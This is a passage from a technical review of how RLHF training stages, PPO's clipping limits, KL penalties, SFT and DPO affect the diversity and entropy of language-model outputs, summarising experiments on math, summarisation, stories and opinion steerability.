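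PPO's clipping affects how fast a policy moves towards the optimum but does not change where the optimum is. Because clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, it can still influence which unusual wordings remain after a short training run.

The learning rate and the length of the run matter in the same way. Developers also have good reason to stop early, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model. Two algorithms with the same optimum can therefore produce different amounts of diversity after the same number of steps without contradicting GX-Chen and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty did not restore diversity, although at the optimum a larger penalty should bring the policy's diversity closer to the reference model's. This finding would not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues either.

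The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, so it predicts a loss of diversity among responses to the same prompt. Responses to different prompts will grow alike only if the reward model favours the same features across prompts. The formula favours whichever response raters prefer, whether familiar or strange. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a frog story with a familiar opening, the optimal policy with β at 0.1 uses that opening about 98 per cent of the time, and it would use a strange opening just as often if 60 per cent preferred that instead.

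## Experiments that change the clip and measure variety

The clip does not change which policy is optimal, but it may make a policy's responses less varied during training. The direct test is to change only the clip and measure variety. Most experiments of this kind train on math problems with verifiable rewards, where a loss of variety can stop a model from learning. The policy's entropy often drops almost to zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. In the first runs for *DAPO*, the model's answers to some problems became nearly identical, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all score the same.

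### The two limits have opposite effects

PPO's clip has an upper limit, clip-high, which acts on tokens with a positive advantage, and a lower limit, clip-low, which acts on tokens with a negative advantage. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed one limit at a time in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*.

Rewards affect entropy too, so Park and colleagues first trained models with rewards of 1 or 0 assigned at random. To a first approximation, random rewards don't raise or lower entropy, so any steady trend should come from the clip.

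For one idealised update rule, they show that the change in entropy at a given point in the text is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here H is the entropy, or average surprise of a token, p_low is the probability that the next token has a ratio below the band, and S_low is the average surprise of such tokens. The other two symbols are the same quantities for tokens above the band. If the tokens outside the band are more surprising than average, both brackets are positive, so clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it.

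Those tokens are more surprising than average if the distribution has a "heavy head", meaning that one token has nearly all the probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 can reach a ratio of at most 1.05, so it can't reach the upper limit, and its probability would have to fall to 0.76 to reach the lower one. The tokens that cross either limit are therefore almost always rare ones. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of positions before training on grade-school math, and at 92 per cent after 360 steps. In two models with about 70 billion parameters, the share of such positions ranged from 66 to 92 per cent.

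Suppose one token has a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, so the entropy is 0.14 bits. If random rewards doubled the rare token's probability, the entropy would rise to 0.24 bits, but an upper limit that stops the probability at 0.024 keeps the entropy at 0.16 bits. If random rewards halved the probability, the entropy would fall to 0.08 bits, but a lower limit that stops the probability at 0.016 keeps the entropy at 0.12 bits. In this example, the upper limit prevents the larger change. The theory gives only the direction of each effect, so experiments have to show which is stronger.

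With both limits at the usual 0.2, clipping at the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, while loosening the lower limit reduced it. Entropy also fell with equal limits in small Llama and OLMo models, and when the random scores came from a biased coin or a normal distribution. The opposing effects remained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001.

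A model that gives every token about the same probability should behave differently, because each token's surprise is close to the entropy and both brackets are close to zero. Park and colleagues trained a Qwen model from random weights for 30 epochs, and its entropy varied by less than 0.0001. But they had to narrow the band to between 0.98 and 1.02 for the clip to act, so the entropy may have stayed steady only because the model changed very little.

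Tightening either limit makes updates more conservative, but in these results only tightening the upper one reduces entropy, so conservative updates do not necessarily narrow a model.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, removed both clip limits at once and found a matching pattern. Under random rewards, the entropy of a Qwen math model with 7 billion parameters fell with the clip and rose without it, although the clip never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. They also correct the theory above. With two possible tokens and no clip, random rewards raise the expected entropy if the likelier token has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it otherwise. Some of the increase without the clip may therefore come from the random rewards.

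Removing the clip also made training unstable. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on random rewards without a clip. Its accuracy on a math test rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance dropped sharply. Researchers still dispute why random rewards can improve some models.

### One update in four versions

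The theory leaves out the shared weights and optimiser momentum of a real model. Park and colleagues therefore ran a matched test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with true rewards for correct answers.

They took one ordinary update, on which the clip has no effect, and then made four identical copies of the model, the optimiser's state and the data. Each copy took a second update, one with neither limit, one with only clip-low, one with only clip-high and one with both. They then measured each model's entropy at the same points in the same texts.

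| Limit switched on | Change in entropy, other limit off | Change in entropy, other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-low | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Clip-high | −1.57 | −1.48 |

The figures are averages over 18 combinations of starting model and data, in thousandths of a nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Together, the two limits lowered entropy by 0.94 thousandths of a nat compared with no clip. The copies differed only in the clip, so this is strong evidence that the clip changes entropy. But the comparison covers a single step, and the effect could grow or fade over a full run.

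### Full training runs with true rewards

Park and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 math problems, with three runs for each version of the clip. They sampled 32 answers to each test problem and reported mean@32, the average accuracy of the answers, and pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

The gap between mean@32 and pass@32 depends on how much success varies between attempts at the same problem. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 on both. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a mean@32 of 50, but its pass@32 is almost 100.

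| Clip | Mean@32 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| Clip-high removed | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |
| Clip-low removed | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |

These are averages over four math tests, and the margins are standard deviations across the three runs. Without clip-high, the model was no more accurate on average but solved more problems at least once. The 5-point gain is suggestive but not conclusive, because with so few runs its standard error is about 2.2. Most of it came from three competition tests, especially the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2. On the easier MATH-500 test, pass@32 fell from 88.3 to 85.7 and its standard deviation rose from 1.2 to 11.3, so at least one run without clip-high probably did much worse there.

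A second experiment tested 15 combinations of the two limits on a 3-billion-parameter model. Pass@32 was strongly correlated with entropy, while mean@32 showed no clear trend. Entropy exploded at every upper limit when the lower limit allowed probability to fall by only 10 per cent, but not when it allowed a fall of 15 per cent. Tightening the lower limit can therefore make training less stable.

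When Park and colleagues removed clip-high and kept clip-low, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true rewards. True rewards can therefore reduce a policy's entropy without clip-high, although clip-high makes the fall steeper.

One possible reason, which doesn't involve the clip, is that training continues on problems the model can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot add to the set of problems the model can solve, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7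 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. On difficult tests, training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised that share above the starting model's.

### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* introduced the best-known change to the clip, called clip-higher, before Park and colleagues explained why it should work. In its early runs, tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore raises that limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, on the grounds that loosening it would drive rare tokens' probabilities to zero.

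This small change compounds over many rounds. At the fastest rate each clip allows, a token's probability takes 22 rounds to rise from 0.01 to 0.50 under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

In *DAPO*'s training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, clip-higher stopped entropy collapse. The AIME 2024 score rose from 36 to 38 per cent, a small part of the full recipe's improvement from 30 to 50. *DAPO* added its changes cumulatively and reported a single score for each step, so the 2-point gain may partly reflect chance or the order of the changes. The entropy result has more support, since *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that clip-higher reduced entropy collapse in GRPO training without a KL penalty. An entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy at a target level also reduced the collapse.

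More entropy is not always better. *DAPO* associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, and recommends a slow rise during training.

### Fitting the band to each token's probability

Because a single upper limit restrains rare tokens much more than common ones, several methods from 2026 calculate a separate band for each token.

In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose Band-constrained Policy Optimization, which limits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions and finds the highest and lowest probability each token can have within that limit. If the method measures divergence in the same direction as TRPO, the recommended limit of 0.05 lets a token with probability 0.02 rise to about 0.10 in one round, and a token at 0.90 rise only to about 0.97. PPO's clip would not restrain the second token's rise.

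In a test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new band clipped about as many tokens in total as the ordinary clip, but it clipped different ones. With the ordinary clip, about 20 per cent of all clipping blocked increases in the probability of tokens that were below 0.2. That share reached 60 per cent at one point in the first 50 steps, as entropy was collapsing. With the new band, it was almost zero, and entropy settled at about 0.2 instead of the ordinary clip's 0.02. The amount of clipping therefore matters less for entropy than whether the clip limits increases in the probability of rare tokens.

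BandPO raised pass@32 from 32.6 with the ordinary clip to 42.0, but clip-higher, the simpler change from *DAPO*, raised it to 40.6. On two larger models, BandPO beat clip-higher on pass@32 by less than half a point.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, use a simpler rule in their method, Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO). The ratio may differ from 1 by at most

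$$\epsilon(p) = \sqrt{\delta / p}$$

where p is the token's old probability and δ is 0.05 by default. A token at 0.02 can then rise to about 0.05 in a round. Cai and colleagues say the rule also restrains common tokens more than PPO does. That is true of their worked example, where δ is 0.02, but not of the default. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, so the default band is wider than PPO's at every probability. RIPO's gains over PPO's clip may therefore come partly from a looser clip overall.

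Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, also change the clipping band during training. They find that raising the probability of rare tokens or lowering that of common ones increases entropy, and that the opposite changes reduce it. One of their schedules first loosens the upper limit for rare tokens to increase entropy, then loosens the lower limit for those tokens in the second half of training to reduce it.

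The table shows each method's average accuracy over the models and math tests in its main comparison. The tests differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method with a fitted band | Ordinary clip | Clip-higher | Fitted band |
|---|---|---|---|
| BandPO, four models | 37.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 |
| RIPO, four models | 18.0 | 19.4 | 23.2 |
| RIPO's band in PPO with a value model, four models | 80.5 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
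| *Flexible Entropy Control*, rise-then-fall schedule, two models | 49.0 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

All the methods improved on the ordinary clip, though their inventors ran the comparisons and may have tuned their own methods more carefully. The third row is closest to the original algorithm, because the other rows use GRPO. In a PPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy fell almost to zero with the ordinary clip and stayed higher with RIPO's band, so entropy collapse under the clip is not limited to GRPO.

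Wider bands for rare tokens did not generally make training less stable. In BandPO's tests on the smallest model, GRPO with the ordinary clip repeatedly collapsed around step 340, while BandPO still had the best scores after 800 steps. RIPO's gradients were smoother than those of the baseline methods. But when Cai and colleagues made RIPO's allowance for rises at least twice as large as its allowance for falls, entropy exploded and training collapsed. The score on AIME 2024 was about 28 per cent, compared with 44 per cent at the default setting.

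Cai and colleagues also found a case where higher entropy did not help a model find solutions. They counted the problems from two hard competitions that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training | Entropy during training | AIME 2025 | Harvard–MIT tournament 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fell almost to zero | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| *DAPO* | Kept growing | 40.0% | 26.7% |
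| RIPO | Fell, then levelled off | 60.0% | 45.3% |

*DAPO* kept the most entropy and solved the fewest problems. Its extra randomness evidently did not consist of useful alternative approaches.

These methods can succeed even if the finished model's responses aren't varied. The rise-then-fall schedule in *Flexible Entropy Control* deliberately lowers entropy at the end of training, and it had the highest average score of the paper's three schedules. It is meant to keep the model trying different approaches while it searches for correct answers, not to give users a range of responses.

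### From math problems to frog stories

Token entropy is a poor guide to how many different ideas a model produces. A model that assigns substantial probability to both "said" and "replied" throughout a story but always tells the same plot has some entropy but no variety of ideas. Another model might choose evenly among three plots with one early token, after which every token is fixed. It tells three different stories, but its entropy averages only 0.008 bits per token over 200 tokens. Pass@32 is more relevant in math, but it measures success, so 32 different correct proofs score the same as one correct proof written 32 times.

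The experiments on clip-high, clip-low and fitted bands used tasks with checkable answers, mostly math, though RIPO was also tested on code and search questions. RLHF for chat differs from these tasks in ways that could weaken the clip's effect. The most likely token appears to have a lower probability in chat. Its average probability was about 60 per cent in Ahmadian and colleagues' chat model, but must have been at least 70 per cent in Park and colleagues' math runs, because it reached 0.9 at 78 per cent of positions. Park and colleagues also took 16 gradient steps per batch, compared with 8 for InstructGPT and 2 for Ahmadian and colleagues, so the clip had more chances to take effect.

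The reward also reduces a chat model's variety more directly than a math model's, because frog stories rarely tie for the top score the way correct math answers do. Raising the clip's upper limit might let the model keep producing unusual stories for longer during training, but it would not change the optimal policy.

PPO's single ε sets both clip limits, so changing it tightens or loosens them together. If clip-high and clip-low move entropy in opposite directions in chat, as they do in math, their effects would partly cancel. Zheng and colleagues found that different values of ε barely changed RLHF, but their test could have missed the separate effects of the two limits on variety.

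## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

The experiments on the clip mostly used math problems, so they don't show how much variety a chat model's responses lose in training, or when. Researchers can measure this by saving a copy of the model from each training stage, giving every copy the same prompts and comparing how much the responses vary. If the responses become more alike from one copy to the next, something in the stage between them caused the change. The comparison cannot show which part of the stage caused it, because a PPO stage introduces the clip, the KL penalty, the reward objective and the preference data together.

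### PPO compared with the model it started from

Kirk and colleagues ran the main controlled comparison of this kind. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. PPO started from the SFT model, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and took four gradient steps on each batch of 256 summaries.

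Summaries of the same post were much more alike after PPO than after SFT, as measured by distinct n-grams and embedding distance. The contradiction-based score showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. The table gives embedding diversity for three of those sizes.

| Size of the OPT model | Same post, SFT | Same post, PPO | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, PPO |
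|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The largest OPT model scored 0.79 on distinct n-grams after SFT and 0.07 after PPO. Each post had a set of 16 summaries, and 16 identical summaries would score about 0.06, so the PPO model's summaries of a given post were nearly identical.

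The evidence that PPO reduces diversity across prompts is much weaker. With LLaMA, PPO's summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike than the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes responses to different prompts more similar. But among the OPT models, the gap between PPO and SFT was widest in the smallest model and absent in the largest.

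The reward model might have caused this convergence by favouring certain features in every summary. To test this, Kirk and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 summaries of a post with the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across different posts, the selected summaries were about as varied as the SFT model's, or more so, in wording and embeddings, so using this reward model does not by itself make summaries converge.

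However, best-of-16 sampling also optimises the reward far less strongly than PPO can. This sampling makes a summary at most 16 times as likely as before. At PPO's theoretical optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.05, a one-point lead in reward multiplies one summary's odds relative to another by about 485 million. The test therefore doesn't show whether PPO's way of training matters or only how strongly it optimises the reward. It also compared only summaries of different posts, while PPO's large loss of variety was among summaries of the same post.

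The PPO model's output was narrower than the SFT model's, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred PPO's summaries to the reference summaries more often than it preferred the SFT model's. This held for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. Human labellers showed less of a preference for PPO in a small check. On Reddit posts, they preferred PPO's summary to the reference 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the SFT model. On news articles, the figure was 30 per cent for both models. Best-of-16 sampling scored higher with GPT-4 than PPO did on both kinds of text, but it requires generating 16 summaries for each one used.

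Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions, which are closer to chat assistants, and found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and PPO. They describe these experiments as initial, and the answers may have been too long for their diversity measures. The PPO model's answers also tended to be longer than the SFT model's.

Another possibility is that the SFT model had already lost much of its variety. The models came from AlpacaFarm, a project that took all its example answers for SFT from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. If those answers were all alike, PPO would have had little variety left to remove. Either way, this study found the large effect of PPO in short summaries, and the effect may not be as large in open-ended chat.

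### Why did a stronger KL penalty reduce variety?

Kirk and colleagues also trained LLaMA with KL coefficients from 0.01 to 1 to see whether a stronger penalty would preserve more variety. As the coefficient rose, per-prompt diversity fell and the summaries generally got worse.

According to the formula for the optimal policy, a stronger penalty should instead make the policy more varied. If the SFT model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, and one scores 0.5 points higher, the optimal policy with a coefficient of 0.05 is about 22,000 times as likely to write the better one. With a coefficient of 1, it is only 1.65 times as likely to do so, so the policy should be almost as varied as the SFT model. The policies trained with strong penalties must therefore have ended up far from their optimum.

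Kirk and colleagues do not explain why, but their training settings suggest a possible reason. They normalised the advantages, which gives them the same spread in every batch. If a strong penalty keeps the real differences between summaries small, this rescaling turns small chance differences into full-sized updates. Random updates can narrow a policy, as probably happened when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded two numbers equally and most runs settled on one of them.

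The other possible reason is that the policy and the value model shared all their layers except the last. A stronger penalty changes the rewards the value model has to predict, and training it to predict them also changes the policy. Both explanations are speculative. Chance may also have played a part, since the error bars show variation in diversity between posts, not between repeated training runs.

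In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) later avoided sampling noise by training a Llama 3.1 model with RLHF on multiple-choice questions. These have so few possible answers that a program can calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly. Weaker penalties made it harder to get the model to take the side that training had opposed, as the theory predicts. The experiment measured which side the model takes, not how much its wording varies, so the comparison with Kirk and colleagues' study is indirect. Still, it suggests that their result came from the way PPO estimated and applied its updates, not from the KL penalty itself.

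### Which stage removes the most variety?

Kirk and colleagues measured how much diversity PPO lost relative to the SFT model, but SFT can also reduce diversity. Earlier studies disagree about which stage matters most. As Karouzos and colleagues summarise them, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward-based stage, while *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) found the steepest drop in story writing at the DPO stage. For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributed the loss to SFT.

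These studies used different models and tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that differences in training data also mattered, and investigated this with Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy from every training stage. They compared 7-billion-parameter models from three training routes on 15 tasks.

The Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources. Both routes continued with DPO and then reinforcement learning. The third route, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

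The table shows how much embedding diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The last three rows cover only WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, 15 tasks | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |
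| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, stories | no SFT | no DPO | −3 to +1 | 97–101% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, while Instruct also lost a large share at DPO. For stories, most of the loss in both routes came at SFT. Another measure estimates how many different kinds of response a set contains. Sixteen stories from the base model contained about 6.9 kinds, while sixteen from Think or Instruct contained about 2.6.

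Instruct had 38 per cent less diversity after SFT than the base model, but its SFT stage actually increased diversity. The stage started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, when only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity was left. Training on the Instruct data raised that to 62 per cent, so SFT can increase diversity as well as reduce it.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of teachers, because two similar teachers tend to give similar answers. This is plausible, and it would also explain why PPO removed so little variety from the AlpacaFarm model, whose examples came from one teacher. But the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added new kinds of task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. DPO's small effect on Think is also hard to interpret, because Think may have had little variety left to lose.

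Reinforcement learning appears to do little harm in this table. However, Olmo 3's training used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and with verifiable rewards, which usually give all correct answers the same score. The Olmo results therefore do not rule out that PPO narrows a model's outputs when it maximises a learned reward, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' experiments.

RL-Zero may also have kept its variety because its training changed the model so little. On grade-school math, the base model answered 56 per cent of problems correctly and the RL-Zero models between 50 and 61 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for Think. A language-model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero's training did not reward good stories, and the judge rated RL-Zero's stories about equal to the base model's.

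Some results were also far below the average of 93 per cent. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity. In the Instruct route, reinforcement learning had its greatest effect on grade-school math, where it removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity. Rewarding correct answers equally therefore did not always preserve variety, which fits the theory that common answers can crowd out rare ones during training.

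Reasoning before each answer could also have reduced the Think models' variety. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the models answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their figures for summaries suggest otherwise. For summaries of Reddit posts, embedding diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when the final Think model answered directly, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, at least for news articles, so the added variety may consist partly of mistakes. On most other tasks, diversity changed little.

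Measures of wording and meaning gave different results for Think's stories. The score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models say much the same thing in more varied words. Counting only word sequences would therefore have suggested that training made Olmo's stories more varied. In Kirk and colleagues' summaries, PPO reduced both n-gram and embedding diversity.

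### Fine-tuning on answers from many people

If SFT reproduces the variety of its data, training on examples from many people should make a narrow model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this with four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. It measures the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two randomly chosen people agree 52 per cent of the time. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers match 82 per cent of the time. The ratio of 82 to 52 is about 1.6, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers are as varied as the people's.

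The test used questions from three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group, and the model chose an answer as a member of it. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied much less than those of the people they were supposed to represent. The fourth, the smaller Qwen model, had a median ratio much closer to 1. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 or more human answers, all four models had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys.

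However, fine-tuning on a small dataset could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio first rose to 2.22 and fell back towards 1 only as the dataset grew.

A simple inequality explains why enough data should work:

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \;\le\; \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's distribution, and C is the probability that two answers drawn from the same distribution match. If the KL divergence between p and q is 0.01, C(p) and C(q) differ by at most 0.1. SFT directly reduces this divergence, so a model that learns the human distribution well must also learn its variety. RLHF gives no such guarantee, because it rewards high-scoring responses regardless of how often people give them.

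The same study found that some models' programs were too varied. It compared the structure of programs each model wrote to solve coding problems with that of human solutions. Programs from both Gemma models varied less than the human ones, while programs from both Qwen models varied more. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four models closer to the human level of variety.

These results show that a fall in diversity does not always move a model away from human variety. But the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from programs that did not work.

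### How much of the lost variety was error?

A model that makes many different mistakes can score well on diversity. Training that removes those mistakes makes its responses more alike, even if the correct ones stay as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the loss of diversity among all responses and among correct responses only. If the second loss is nearly as large as the first, training has narrowed the correct answers too.

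| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Following instructions about format (IFEval) | 83% |
| Math, three sets of problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programs from descriptions (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the apparent loss of variety came from models writing fewer wrong programs. On instructions about format, most of the loss was a real narrowing in the range of acceptable responses the models gave. The same measured loss of variety can therefore result from quite different changes.

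The remaining variety can be useful even when only one answer is correct. On grade-school math problems, sampling 16 solutions and choosing the most common final answer raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to Think's attempts being nearly identical. Think also had little room to improve, because a single attempt was already correct 93 per cent of the time.

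In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) combined quality and diversity in one measure. For code, they wrote 108 prompts that specify the form of the input but leave the purpose of the program open. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it returned a result for every test input without an error, and two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results.

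For stories, a language model judged the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair. The distance between two stories was the product of their quality scores, multiplied by one minus their similarity. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.5 and share a similarity of 0.2 have a distance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.20. If the qualities are 0.9 and the similarity is 0.6, the distance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32. The second pair scores higher although its stories are much more alike.

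The table compares models after reinforcement learning with related models after SFT or DPO. Each figure is an effect size, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means the reinforcement-learning model scored higher. The paper counts figures above 0.8 or below −0.8 as large.

| Measure | Code, compared with SFT | Code, compared with DPO | Stories, compared with SFT | Stories, compared with DPO |
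|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.19 | 0.10 | 5.79 | 0.51 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −0.01 | −4.67 | −0.40 |
| Distinct word sequences | −1.20 | −0.78 | 3.60 | 0.28 |
| Diversity, counting quality | 2.49 | −0.14 | 2.76 | 0.59 |

The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote better programs and stories than the SFT models, but their outputs were more similar to one another. They still showed more variety when the measure accounted for quality. Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference training gives users more useful variety, because the increase in good responses outweighs the greater similarity among them.

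For code, this conclusion is reasonable if a user wants as many different working programs as possible from a fixed number of attempts. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from the reinforcement-learning models duplicated one another far more often than those from the SFT models, with an effect size of −3.12.

One of the two formulas for code is also flawed because it treats any pair of one valid and one invalid program as different. Sixteen valid programs that all do the same thing, together with sixteen invalid ones, would score 0.52 out of 1. Comparing only the valid programs avoids this problem.

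The result for stories depends on how much weight quality should get. Multiplying the two quality scores gives it a large weight, and a reader who finds all the stories well written but alike may disagree with that choice. The same language model judged both quality and similarity, so any bias it has toward conventional stories would also affect the result.

### Is PPO worse than DPO?

Unlike DPO, PPO clips its updates, so a direct comparison could show whether PPO's update method further reduces variety. The DPO columns in the table above come closest to such a comparison. For code, further reinforcement learning left overall diversity almost unchanged but reduced the variety of word sequences. For stories, diversity fell slightly when measured without regard to quality but rose slightly when quality was taken into account. All these differences were much smaller than most of those between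 SFT and reinforcement learning.

This is weak evidence about PPO itself. Shypula and colleagues classed a model trained with both DPO and PPO as a PPO model. They also avoided pairing models from different developers' training recipes, so the comparison appears to rest on three Tülu 3 models, two trained with PPO and one with GRPO. All three had gone through DPO before reinforcement learning, so the figures measure what reinforcement learning changed after DPO, not the effect of using PPO instead of DPO.

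The large difference from SFT also includes the effect of DPO. Going from SFT to DPO already reduced diversity, measured without regard to quality, by an effect size of 1.61 for stories and 1.52 for code. Much of the narrowing therefore happened without PPO's clipping. A cleaner test would train one copy of an SFT model with PPO and another with DPO on the same preferences, then compare them at the same quality.

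### Can the model still give other answers when asked?

A model that always tells the same kind of frog story may still be able to write a different one when a user describes it. All the comparisons so far sampled responses to ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether a model has lost the ability to give other responses or just rarely gives them unasked. Dierking and colleagues measured a model's default responses separately from its ability to give others. They call a model steerable if it takes a particular view when instructed to.

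One study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options that express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. It trained separate copies of a model to favour one side or the other, using SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. It then tested checkpoints from different points in training.

All three methods made the favoured side increasingly dominant. With SFT, the models chose it on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became less able to choose the other side when prompted to. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although their ability to switch sides on request declined later in that format. Clipping cannot explain the effect under SFT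 or DPO because neither method uses it.

A model can fail to follow a steering instruction even though it recognises which answer expresses the requested view, or because it no longer recognises that answer. Dierking and colleagues asked the models to match answers to views, and the models also failed at this on most of the questions where steering failed.

The lost steerability was easy to restore. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had almost none left and trained them only to match answers to views. After a small number of updates, the models followed more than 90 per cent of steering instructions on new questions, and they mostly kept their trained habit when the prompt asked for no particular view. The matching prompts resembled the steering prompts, which may account for part of the recovery, but its speed suggests that much of the ability was still present in the model.

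The training data were deliberately one-sided. Real preference data mix many values, so a chat model may lose less steerability than these models did. The experiment also tested opinions rather than literary style, and it remains unclear whether a model that has settled into one kind of story loses the ability to write other kinds in the same way.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent a single view from taking over. The developer chooses a target for how often each view should appear, and training penalises the policy for departing from it. For a single prompt, the optimal share of a view s is proportional to

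$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\,1-\alpha}\; q(s)^{\,\alpha}$$

where p_RLHF is the view's share under ordinary RLHF, q is its target share, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the strength of the new penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would reduce a minority view to 1.7 per cent of responses and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the minority view would appear in about 12 per cent of responses. Within each view, the policy would still prefer the same responses as before.

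A practical version of this method applied PPO-style updates to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In two preliminary tests, the model came to favour the rewarded side of one cultural value, while its answers on another moved closer to the target mix. PPO-style training can therefore preserve some range of views if the objective rewards it.

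## Studies of the preference labels: do raters reward the safe and familiar?

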